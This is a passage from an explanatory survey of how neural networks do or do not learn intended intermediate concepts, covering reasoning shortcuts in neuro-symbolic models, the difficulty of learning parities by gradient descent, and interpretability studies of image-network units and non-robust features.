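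They also proved that if the labels allow no joint shortcut in which the model commits to one reading of each input, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the correct concepts and rule, up to renaming. The proof assumes that a model gains nothing by dividing its probability between readings that lead to different answers. MNIST-Add meets the condition on the labels when the model processes the digits separately, but in practice this did not ensure that a model learned the right digits. A concept bottleneck model, which passes its digit probabilities to a learned rule, scored 98% on the sums but only 74% on the digits and 37% on the rule. With a small extra term in the loss, it scored 98% on the sums, 99% on the digits and 100% on the rule. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a network's "7" answers that are right with the share of the 7s it finds, averaged over the digits.

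On the parity task, every system failed to learn the digits. DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule from the start, scored 99% on the labels and 43% on the digits. Two systems that learn the rule as a truth table scored 94% and 99% on the labels, but their F1 score on the digits was only 7%, and they read 20% and 22% of the digits correctly. These digit results are close to what a model would get if it used one name for all odd digits and another for all even ones. With the best matching of names to digits, that model would get two of the ten digits right, an accuracy of 20%. Its F1 score would be one third for each of those two digits and zero for the other eight, an average of 6.7%. The measure of merging was 0.80 for both systems, which also fits a model that uses only two of its ten names.

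The networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, distinguished airplanes from dogs even though both had the same label. The two findings are compatible, because Bortolotti and colleagues measured the digits the model outputs, and its hidden layers may still distinguish more digits than the output does.

A learned rule can also be wrong on inputs missing from the training data. The concept bottleneck model's training data for parity included every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can then read even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and subtract the second from the first. This gives 0 for two odd or two even digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, but the missing combination gives −1, which is not a valid answer. The F1 scores show how badly such models did on the missing pairs and the effect of adding labels.

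| Labels in addition to parity | Combinations in the training data | Missing combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% |
| Correct answers for the rule, given the true digits | 99% | 1% |
| Digits | 97% | 40% |
| Both | 97% | 97% |

Neither labelling every digit nor teaching the rule was enough on its own. Reading the digits correctly does not determine how to combine an even digit with a later odd one, and the rule works only if the digit reader gives the digits the same meanings as the rule does.

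### Labels for some of the digits

The most direct remedy for shortcuts is concept supervision, which adds labels for some or all of the concepts to the training data. How many labels are needed depends on how much the task leaves undetermined. In MNIST-Half, labelling only the 2s removes both shortcuts, because the readings of 3 and 4 follow from that of 2. In the parity task with the rule given, labelling the 3s prevents the network from swapping odd and even, but each of the other nine digits still has five possible readings. Even with nine digits labelled, the tenth would still be ambiguous.

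Marconato and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST-EvenOdd, another addition task. Its training data contain 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight of even digits and eight of odd digits. Since no pair mixes even and odd digits, the network can label even digits as odd ones, and odd as even, without changing the sums. All the networks processed the digits separately, which had been enough when the data contained every pair. Here, their F1 scores were between 85% and 99% on the sums and below 1% on the digits. The researchers then tried three additions to the training and measured the F1 score on the digits.

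| Addition | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Even use of all digits | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Digit labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Digit labels and even use | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

The limited digit labels did little on their own, but they worked well for two of the three systems when combined with a term that rewards the network for using all ten digits equally often. That term assumes the concepts are equally common, which is not true in many tasks.

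The BDD-OIA task is to choose a vehicle's possible actions in photographs of real traffic, using 21 yes/no concepts such as whether the road is clear. Adding labels for these concepts raised DeepProbLog's F1 score on the concepts from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered its score on the actions from 71.4% to 68.2%. The labels did not help for left turns, because many of the annotations were wrong.

Xu found that extra labels had no visible effect in one case. Xu labelled the true digits in a quarter of the training pairs whose product was zero, and the networks made 101 hidden mistakes, compared with 94 without those labels. Xu suggests that the networks had already learned each digit from the 90% of its pairs in which the other digit was not zero.

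### Reconstruction, further tasks and further rules

Reconstruction, which needs no labels, requires the network to rebuild the image from the digit it predicts and some additional variables for handwriting style. If it predicts the same digit for 2s and 4s, that digit doesn't determine which one to draw. Both shortcuts in MNIST-Half merge two digits in this way, so reconstruction in principle rules them out, provided that the network rebuilds each image from the digit predicted for that image. But it cannot rule out swapping 1s and 3s in the parity task. It also cannot rule out the shortcuts if the style variables encode the digit's identity, which the theory assumes they do not.

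In MNIST-EvenOdd, reconstruction alone had no effect on the digits. Bortolotti and colleagues tested parity with a learned rule and found that neither reconstruction nor a reward for using all digits improved the digit scores. Contrastive learning, which here trains the network to read altered copies of an image the same way, kept the model from merging digits but did not make it more accurate at naming them.

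A second task with the same digits can remove shortcuts that the first allows. In MNIST-Half, suppose the labels also gave the products 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8. The reading (3, 2, 3) would give 6 and 9, and (4, 1, 2) would give 4 and 8, so neither would fit. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a small set of digit pairs. Networks trained only on sums had F1 scores of about 0% on the digits, and those trained only on products scored between 38% and 78%. With both tasks, all three systems scored above 98%. It is difficult, however, to find a second task that depends on the same concepts in a different way.

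Takemura and Inoue add constraints to the rule. For MNIST-Half, one constraint requires the first image to be a 2 and the second a 3 whenever the sum is 5. Reading them as 3 and 2 instead raises the loss. They encode all rules and constraints in one matrix, with an entry for each possible pair of readings, and report significantly fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods. They credit this to the direct link between the network's outputs and the entries. But the constraints supply much of the missing information. In this dataset a sum of 5 always comes from a 2 followed by a 3, so the constraint gives the network as much information about the two images as digit labels would.

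A network can also satisfy a constraint without learning the intended concept. In another of their tasks, the network gets no labels for 6s, only the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, in which case it learns nothing about 6s.

### Models that report uncertainty about their concepts

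When the labels don't determine a digit, a model could at least express uncertainty about it. Three networks, each using a different one of the three readings of MNIST-Half, would agree on 0 and 1, but for a 2 they would output 2, 3 and 4. Averaging their digit probabilities would therefore show uncertainty for exactly the digits that the training data leave open. Ordinary training does not lead a single network to this result. If the network gave each of the three possible readings a probability of one third, separately for each image, the correct sum for a 2 and a 3 would have a probability of only one third, whereas using any one reading for both images gives that sum a probability of 1.

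Training several networks to read the digits differently from one another can reveal when the labels leave the digits ambiguous. Bortolotti and colleagues adapted BEARS, a method that does this, to models that also learn the rule linking digits to labels. On the parity task, the F1 score on the digits rose from 7% to 30%, and the measure of how much the model merged different digits fell from 0.80 to 0.22. On MNIST-Add, where there was no ambiguity, the score on the sums fell from 91% to 76%.

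*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) turns a trained model's single answers into sets of candidates. Its method, COCOCO, uses labelled examples held out from training to measure how much probability the model typically gives the correct answer, and calculates a threshold from this. The set includes every candidate whose probability is above the threshold. On average over new inputs, it contains the correct answer with at least a chosen probability, whether or not the model's own probabilities are reliable.

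COCOCO builds one set of digit pairs and one set of sums, and removes whatever has no counterpart in the other. If the digit pairs are 7 + 5 and 7 + 6 and the sums are 11 and 12, it removes 7 + 6 because 13 is not among the sums, and 11 because neither pair adds up to it. If each set originally has a 95% probability of containing the truth, there is at least a 90% probability that both still contain it after this step, provided the rule is correct.

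The method does not repair a shortcut. If a network read 2s as 3s, the true digit would often get almost no probability on the labelled examples, and the threshold would drop until the sets contained nearly every digit. Detecting the shortcut this way also requires digit labels, though perhaps fewer than training on them would. With sum labels alone, one can guarantee only that the true digits are among all the pairs that fit the likely sums, and ten pairs add up to 9.

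## When gradient descent can find an intermediate concept

Training can miss a concept even if the task requires it and the labels determine it. Early in training, when most weights are still close to their random initial values, a feature grows mainly if it correlates with the label on its own. A concept that helps only in combination with others may not start to grow, because the network has not learned the others yet.

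### The signal for a detector of 7s

Suppose a network in the running example has just begun training, so its output is close to 0 and it gives each half of the digits a probability of about 1/2. One hidden unit happens to detect 7s, with an output c(x) of 1 for a 7 and 0 for any other digit. With the cross-entropy loss, gradient descent changes the unit's output weight in proportion to the average of

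c(x) × (y − 1/2)

where y is 1 for the label "5–9" and 0 for "0–4". If the ten digits are equally frequent, a tenth of the images show a 7, and all of these have y = 1, so the average is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The weight starts to grow at the first step. Other detectors get a stronger signal, or none.

| The unit detects | Probability of "5–9" when it is on | Probability of "5–9" when it is off | Signal |
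|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 4/9 | 0.05 |
| 7 or 9 | 1 | 3/8 | 0.10 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 or 7 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

This helps to explain how individual digits could appear in Snyder and Vishwanath's circuits, but not why a network would learn them rather than larger groups. A detector for the whole upper half gets five times the signal of a detector for 7s. The resemblance among images of 7s favours the single digit, because it lets a unit align with them, as in Yang and colleagues' model of four clusters.

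Now suppose the network receives two digits and must report whether their sum is odd. If the first digit is a 7, the sum is odd when the second is even, which happens half the time. The sum is also odd half the time when the first digit is not a 7, so the average of c(x) × (y − 1/2) is zero. The same holds for every feature of the first image alone, including "the first digit is odd", even though the task requires only that concept and its counterpart for the second digit. The gradient for the unit's incoming weights is also zero, because it too is an average of some function of the first image multiplied by y − 1/2.

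Whether the signal is missing depends on both the label and the data. If the label were the sum itself, its average would be 11.5 when the first digit is 7 and 8.7 when it isn't. The networks that Xu trained on sums did learn to recognize the digits. Parity would also give a signal if 60% of the digits were odd, because the sum would be odd with probability 0.4 if the first digit were odd and 0.6 if it were even.

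Even when all digits are equally frequent, a unit that responds to both images can get a signal from the parity of the sum. Suppose the unit is on only when both digits are odd. The sum is then always even when the unit is on, and odd two thirds of the time when it is off. But a unit with random weights barely distinguishes odd digits from even ones. If its response has a correlation of 0.1 with oddness in each image, the combined signal is roughly 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for two images and 0.001 for three.

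### Parities of a few unknown bits

Researchers isolate this problem by replacing the images with bits. In a sparse parity problem, the input is n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner must find which k bits determine the label.

Partly correct guesses do not help. If the label is x₁x₂x₃ and the learner guesses x₁x₂x₄, the product of the guess and the label is x₃x₄, since the squares of x₁ and x₂ are 1. This product averages zero, so the guess agrees with the label half the time, just like a guess with no correct bits. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. The number of sets of k bits out of n grows roughly as n^k for a fixed k.

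The examples contain enough information to solve the problem. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, note that the number of examples needed in principle grows only as k log n, and that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, quickly finds the solution if no labels are wrong. But methods that learn only from averages over many examples, with each average measured with some error, need on the order of n^k measurements. Gradient descent is one of these methods, because a gradient is such an average.

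Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient depends on the rule that the network is supposed to learn. Let H be a set of possible rules whose labels are uncorrelated with each other. If one draws the rule at random from H, the variance of the gradient at any fixed setting of the weights is at most

G² / |H|

where |H| is the number of rules and G bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. Any subset of 30 bits defines a parity, which gives 2³⁰ rules, about a billion. Whichever of them produced the labels, the gradient is almost the same, so following it reveals almost nothing about the rule. The bound holds for every architecture, so a larger network does not remove the problem. In their experiments with randomly chosen parities, networks made no progress beyond chance at around 30 bits.

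### Progress that the loss does not show

For small k, the signal is weak but not zero. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of n = 10, 20 or 30. In every main set-up, with a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the random starts led to a perfect solution within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), meaning n raised to a constant multiple of k, which is close to the theoretical limit.

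In most set-ups, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. If training were a random search that eventually succeeded by luck, some runs would succeed early, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million trials of one set-up. The time to a solution also depended much more on the initial weights than on the particular examples.

They traced the progress to a small difference between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant bits. For example, a ReLU unit that starts with a weight of 1 on each of five ±1 bits is on when most of the bits are +1. If the label is x₁x₂, the weight on bit i changes in proportion to the average of x₁x₂xᵢ, counting inputs that leave the unit off as zero. For the first bit, x₁x₂x₁ equals x₂, which is more often +1 than −1 when the unit is on. The average is 0.1875 for each relevant bit and −0.0625 for each of the other three.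 Each relevant bit is therefore correlated with the label among the inputs that switch the unit on, even though no single bit is correlated with it over all inputs.

This difference shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so measuring it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Barak and colleagues proved that an ordinary two-layer network can learn a parity this way in relatively few steps, but each step in their proof uses an enormous batch of examples.

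An idealised network shows why the error stays flat for so long. It splits the bits into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, and multiplies together k weighted sums, one per block. The weight on each relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. With three blocks and every weight starting at 1, the relevant weights follow w(t) = 1/(1 − t), where t is the training time in suitable units, and the irrelevant weights stay at 1. For blocks of 100 bits, this gives approximately the following accuracies.

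| Training time t | Weight on each relevant bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 99.9% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled, but 99 other bits in each block still mask their effect. A researcher who watched only the accuracy would conclude that the network had learned nothing, and if they stopped training then, they would never see the concept appear.

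### Data that reward partial steps

A small change to the data can make a parity much easier to learn. In *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) trained a two-layer ReLU network on the parity of five bits out of 128. Training failed completely when each bit was equally likely to be +1 or −1, but the same network reached a perfect solution when each bit was +1 with probability 0.6.

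The bias gives each bit an average of 0.2. A relevant bit's correlation with the label is the average of the product of the other four relevant bits, which is only 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. But the correlation rises as a partial solution includes more of the relevant bits. It is 0.008 for the product of two, 0.04 for three, and 0.2 for four. With unbiased bits, all of these correlations are zero.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz turned this observation into a condition for learning Boolean circuits, in which each gate combines two yes/no values into one. Write yes and no as +1 and −1, and let c be the average product of a gate's output and the label y. The local-correlation condition requires

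|c| > E[y] + Δ

for every gate that influences the answer. Here E[y] is the average label, taken to be zero or positive, and Δ is a fixed positive margin. A gate must therefore predict the label somewhat better than always giving the more common answer does. In the task with 0–4 and 5–9, the average label is 0 and "is a 7" has c = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, so the concept meets the condition for any margin below 0.2. In the parity task with equally frequent digits, c is zero.

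Their proof analyzes gradient descent that trains the network one layer at a time. Each small part of the network receives one of four patterns of two bits. If the true gate's output is positively correlated with the label, the loss pushes the part's output up for patterns that turn the gate on and down for patterns that turn it off, so the part learns to copy the gate. If the gate's output is uncorrelated with the label, the loss pushes the part's output toward the same value for all four patterns, so the part does not learn to separate them as the gate does.

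Under further conditions on the data, such as independent input bits, this procedure recovers every gate that matters. The theorem gives a strong match between features and intermediate concepts, but only because the network has the same tree-shaped wiring as the circuit, so training has to find what each gate computes but not which inputs belong together. It is also uncertain whether natural data meet the correlation condition. As a first check, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a network on a single 3-by-3-pixel patch from each photograph in the ImageNet dataset. The correct class was among its top five predictions 2.6% of the time, versus 0.5% for random guessing. This shows that small patches correlate with the label, but not that the intermediate concepts people use do too.

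A label can provide partial credit even when the inputs are unbiased. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared the product of ten bits with a sum of ten products:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀

A five-layer network with 30 input bits learned the sum almost perfectly, but the same network made no progress when trained only on the sum's last term, the product of ten bits. The bit x₁ correlates with the sum by itself, so the network trained on the sum learned x₁ first, then x₁x₂, and so on up to the product of all ten.

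A simple search shows the advantage of finding the bits one at a time. A search for all ten at once has about 30 million possible sets to check. If x₁ can be confirmed first, there are 29 candidates for the second bit, then 28 for the third, and so on, for at most 255 checks in total. The staircase property generalises this. A function of ±1 bits, written as a weighted sum of products of those bits, has the property if every product of two or more bits contains another product in the sum with exactly one bit fewer. Abbe and colleagues proved that a network can learn such functions in time polynomial in the number of bits and terms. Their proof uses squaring units and trains one layer at a time, but the experiment used a standard network and ordinary training.

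Training layers together can also succeed where training them one by one fails. In an example from Barak and colleagues, a deep network learned a parity with near-perfect accuracy, although layer-by-layer training did no better than chance. The local-correlation condition describes one way to learn a concept efficiently, but a network can learn some small problems without it.

### Three handwritten digits and a hand-built tree

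In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) moved from bits to MNIST images. They placed three random digits side by side and trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units to predict whether the sum was odd. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, while linear models, which only learn weights for features fixed in advance, barely beat chance. On a single digit, the network did only slightly better than the linear models.

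If the network decided whether each digit was odd and then combined the results, it would need about 92% accuracy on each digit to reach 80% on the sum. However, Daniely and Malach did not examine the hidden units, so the network may instead have used features that depend on several digits at once.

Their theorem does not explain this result, because it assumes data in which each relevant bit correlates with the label. In half of its examples, all the relevant bits are equal. If the number of relevant bits is odd, their product, which is the label, then equals each of them, so each bit has a correlation of 1/2 with the label. Random digits have no such pattern. The hidden progress that Barak and colleagues found for three bits is a more likely explanation, although they did not test it on images.

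With many more inputs, training can fail even when a simple solution exists and every input matters. In *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, Nye and Saxe (2018) built a network by hand that computes the parity of 32 bits as a tree. Each layer combines neighbouring pairs, so 31 two-bit parities are enough. They added random noise to the network's weights and trained it on 100,000 batches of 1,000 inputs. Training restored the solution after a little noise but not after more. Typical random weights are far outside the range from which the network recovered.

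Nye and Saxe then fixed the wiring of the tree and trained only the weights that the hand-built solution uses. The network recovered from more noise than before, but it still failed when it started from typical random weights, so specifying which bits to combine was not enough. The intermediate parities in the tree are useful once all of them are in place, and training keeps them. But none of them correlates with the label on its own, so the gradient does not push the network toward learning the first one.

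### Labels for the intermediate concept

If the final label gives no signal for a concept, researchers can label the concept directly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with images of straight lines that slope up or down. Each example has k images, and its label records whether the number of downward slopes is even or odd. One convolutional network gives each image a single score, and a second network combines the scores.

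This architecture makes the slope necessary. Replacing an upward line with a downward one changes the correct answer, and the second network receives only a score for each image, so the first network must score the two lines differently for the answer to always be right. Yet training on only the final labels worked for one or two images and failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When the researchers also trained the first network on the slope of each line, the whole system reached a good solution within 2,500 steps for every k they tried.

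They attribute the failure to gradients that carry too little information, not to training getting stuck in a bad solution. For a simplified version of the task, they proved that the signal about the slopes shrinks exponentially with k. In the actual experiment, they compared the gradient's average with its random variation between examples. For three or more images, the average was so small that the variation could hide it completely.

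Labels for the slope thus make the right reading learnable. The final labels already rule out wrong readings here, whereas in MNIST-Half the digit labels do that.

Training can also fail to produce a digit classifier when the training signal has to pass through several further stages to reach it. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) stacked extra modules on an MNIST classifier and trained everything together. With one module, accuracy was nearly 99%. Three of ten runs learned to classify all the digits with two modules, one did with three, and none did with four.

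Step-by-step supervision extends the use of hints to longer chains. For a parity of ten bits, the training data could include the product of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on. Each step would then be a parity of only two quantities, the previous result and one new bit. The staircase function adds these partial products together in one label, whereas step-by-step supervision gives each its own label. In both cases, whoever designs the labels chooses the order of the steps, so any resulting match with human concepts is partly due to that design.

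### When the hint was unnecessary

A network's failure to learn a task without hints does not prove that it needs them. Çağlar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio devised a task using pentominoes, which are shapes made of five squares. Each image contains three pentominoes, rotated and scaled at random, and the network has to determine whether all three have the same shape. Standard networks did no better than chance, according to *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (Ramapuram and Webb, 2018). When Gülçehre and Bengio first trained part of the network to identify the shapes, the test error fell to 6.7%.

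Ramapuram and Webb then reached 1% error on the same training set without any hints. They used a small general-purpose network with more recent techniques for scaling activity, choosing initial weights and adjusting the step size. With more data, they solved the task completely. Even a reproduction of the original network began to improve after more than 1,000 passes through the data, so the final label did contain a usable signal.

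Ramapuram and Webb replaced the task with a harder one called All-Pairs. In one version, an image contains eight symbols of up to four types, and the label records whether all of them can be matched in identical pairs. This requires an even count of each type, so the task contains several parities. A standard 34-layer image network averaged 79% accuracy, but a simple network solved the task easily when given the symbol counts. They then designed a network that compares each part of the image with a few learned patterns and adds up the results over the whole image. It reached 100% accuracy without labels for the symbols. Adding up matches is close to counting, so the architecture provided much of the missing intermediate concept.

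The features learned without hints can also differ from the concept in the hint. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) uses a version of the task with two pentominoes and tests networks on shapes not seen in training. "Richer" networks, whose hidden features change more during training, needed substantially fewer training shapes to succeed. In such a network, the researchers found units whose weights for the two shapes were roughly parallel or opposite. These units add or subtract the same features of both shapes, which allows the network to compare them directly. Gülçehre and Bengio's hint taught the network to name each shape first, but names learned for the training shapes don't help with new ones.

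## Image networks: objects people recognise and patterns they cannot see

Photographs of bedrooms usually show a bed, and photographs of most other places do not. A bed detector by itself therefore correlates with the label "bedroom", unlike an odd-digit detector in a parity task, so its weight can grow from the first steps of training. Networks that learn to name scenes develop units that detect objects, even though none of their labels names an object.

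In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two convolutional networks with the same architecture. One had learned to name 1,000 kinds of object from the ImageNet collection, and the other 205 kinds of scene from the Places collection. The researchers first tested which parts of a photograph the scene network needed. They took photographs in which people had outlined every object and deleted one object at a time, always the one whose removal least lowered the score of the correct scene, until the network named the wrong scene. At the end, the bed remained in 87% of bedroom photographs, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. A bookcase remained in 96% of bookstore photographs.

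People looked at the 60 image regions that most activated each unit in a network trained to recognise scenes, and named any theme the regions shared. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a particular type of lamp. Another 115 detected no object. The number of units that detected an object correlated with how often the object occurs (0.54), and more strongly with the number of scene types for which it is the most informative object (0.84). The network trained on ImageNet, whose labels include many animals, had 15 units for dogs. Which objects a network learns to detect therefore depends heavily on its task.

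### How Network Dissection scores a unit

People who look at a unit's favourite images can usually think of some theme. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, made the test stricter with the overlap score that Freiesleben later cited, which they computed for a fixed list of 1,197 concepts. Let M_k(x) be the region of image x where unit k is more active than at 99.5% of all positions, and L_c(x) the region that people marked as concept c. Added up over the images, the score is:

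IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The detection threshold of 0.04 is fairly hard to reach for large concepts such as beds and skies but easy to reach for small objects, because the unit's region always covers 0.5% of the image area. If a concept covers 5% of the image, a unit that is active only on that concept scores 0.5/5 = 0.1. To reach 0.04, the unit needs 42% of its active region to lie on the concept. For a concept that covers 0.5% of the image, 8% is enough.

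Bau and colleagues also checked the labels with people, using a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on scenes. Raters agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. The best-matching concept fitted 71% of these units, while a description written by a person fitted 91%.

Researchers tested whether individual units in a layer match concepts more often than other directions do. They multiplied the layer's activity f(x) by a random rotation Q, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation need not change the network's answers, because the next layer can undo it. If g is the rest of the network, then g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)).

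Training had thus aligned concepts with single units far more often than chance would, although accuracy did not require it. This may be because a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives units a role that other directions lack. The alignment is easy to disturb. When the researchers added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, the number of detectors dropped considerably, while accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%.

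The training task also affected how many detectors a network developed and of what kind. Networks trained on scene labels developed more detectors than those trained on object labels. Networks trained on tasks made from the images themselves, such as reassembling a cut-up photograph, developed many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

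### Removing the detectors

A unit can match a concept without affecting the answer, so in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed units from VGG-16, which they had trained to name 365 types of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to airplanes, although the labels included only places such as "runway" and "hangar". Its overlap score was only 0.09, but a simple threshold on its strongest activity separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A unit with a low overlap score can therefore still be a fairly good detector.

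For each type of scene, the researchers ranked the units by how much removing each one harmed the network's ability to tell that scene from all others. For "ski resort", the top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
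| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the 20 units most important for a scene type lowered accuracy on that type to 53.0%, averaged across all scene types. Freiesleben had inferred from removals of single units that a network could probably lose all 37 of its airplane units without much harm. This result makes that less plausible, because it shows that a small group of units can be indispensable for a class. It does not refute the inference, because Bau and colleagues chose each group by its importance for a scene and not by the concept it matched.

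In a second experiment, they did choose units by concept, this time in networks that generate images. These networks learn to produce realistic pictures from random numbers, without any human labels. In a network that generated pictures of churches, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had covered. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky. Changing the features altered the output much as we would expect from the human concepts, which is the third grade of match. The networks cannot have learned these concepts from labels, though people did choose what to photograph.

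An earlier finding seems to conflict with these. Ari Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that removing units selective for a single class damaged overall accuracy no more than removing other units, according to *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). Chen, Ding and colleagues also concluded, in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019), that such easily interpreted units are not critical to how well a network generalises.

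Part of the conflict comes from how damage is measured. With 365 equally common scenes, a network that could no longer recognise ski resorts would lose at most 0.27 percentage points of overall accuracy. The studies also looked at different kinds of units. Morcos and colleagues examined selectivity for the network's output classes, but a tree unit is not selective for any one scene, because trees grow in parks, forests and ski resorts. Bau and colleagues found that units important for many scenes matched human concepts more closely than units important for one scene or none.

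### Units that respond to several things

Some units match more than one concept. In the network GoogLeNet, Bau and colleagues found one unit that responded to horses and dogs and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. The first could detect something the two animals share, but the second is harder to describe. Units that respond to several concepts, called polysemantic units, may be unavoidable. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to each other. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out that a network with more independent concepts than units therefore has to spread concepts over several units and use units for several concepts.

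Each concept can still have its own direction if the network tolerates some interference. Suppose two units without a ReLU store three concepts, and only one concept is present at a time.

| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 0.71 × (unit 1 + unit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| B | −0.97 | 0.26 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.26 | −0.97 | −0.5 |

Unit 1 is positive for A and C, and unit 2 for A and B, so neither stands for a single concept. But the weighted sum in the last column is positive only for A, and similar sums exist for B and C. A ReLU in the next layer can turn the −0.5 into zero. But if A and B are present together and their activities add up, the sum for A falls to 0.5, so the arrangement works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

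This suggests looking for directions as well as units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learned 512 directions in ResNet18, a smaller and more recent network than VGG-16, and scored them with Network Dissection. Of these, 407 passed the same lenient threshold of 0.04. Together they covered 269 concepts, many more than the 93 that matched units in VGG-16, though the networks differ. Only 66 of the 269 concepts were objects, while 165 were scenes, which are less surprising to find in a network trained to name scenes.

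### Training on labels that look wrong

Image networks also rely on patterns that people do not use. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to alter a network's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these examples often result from features that predict the label well, whereas many researchers had treated them as malfunctions.

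For a task with the labels y = 1 and y = −1, they rescale each feature f to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and call it useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average of

min over δ of y × f(x + δ)

is also positive, where δ ranges over all the small changes an adversary may make to the image. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called non-robust.

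An invented example shows how a feature can be highly predictive and still easy to reverse. Each image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Every pixel is 0.01 brighter than average in one class and 0.01 darker in the other, but independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 hides this difference in any single pixel. Averaging over all the pixels reduces the noise to 0.3/√10,000 = 0.003, so the average brightness identifies the class in more than 99.9% of images. Shifting every pixel by 0.02 towards the other class reverses the difference, so the same rule is then wrong in more than 99.9% of images. A person would not see the original difference or the change.

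To test whether networks use such features in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set from CIFAR-10:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. They took a training photograph, for instance of a dog, and picked a class at random, for instance "cat".
3. They changed the pixels slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the network classified the photograph as a cat.
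4. They stored the altered photograph with the label "cat".

To a person, the result is a set of clear photographs with unrelated labels. The researchers trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
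|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random label for each photograph | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for a whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random labels, a little visible information could still have leaked into the altered images, and Gabriel Goh later found that such leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy. The last row rules out this explanation. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from ears and tails will classify real dogs as cats, so learning from visible features lowers its score. The 43.7% accuracy on ten classes must therefore come from patterns that people cannot see, and these patterns must also occur in the normal photographs.

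In another experiment, they used a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which researchers alter the training images to cause errors and train the network to classify them correctly. For each photograph, they took an unrelated one and adjusted it until this network's last hidden layer responded to both in nearly the same way. They then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way. Small changes to an image misled it less often than a network trained on the original photographs. Removing the non-robust features from the data was therefore enough to change what an ordinary network learned.

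Different networks seem to learn the same invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 also misled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Networks can therefore give the same answers because they share features that people do not use.

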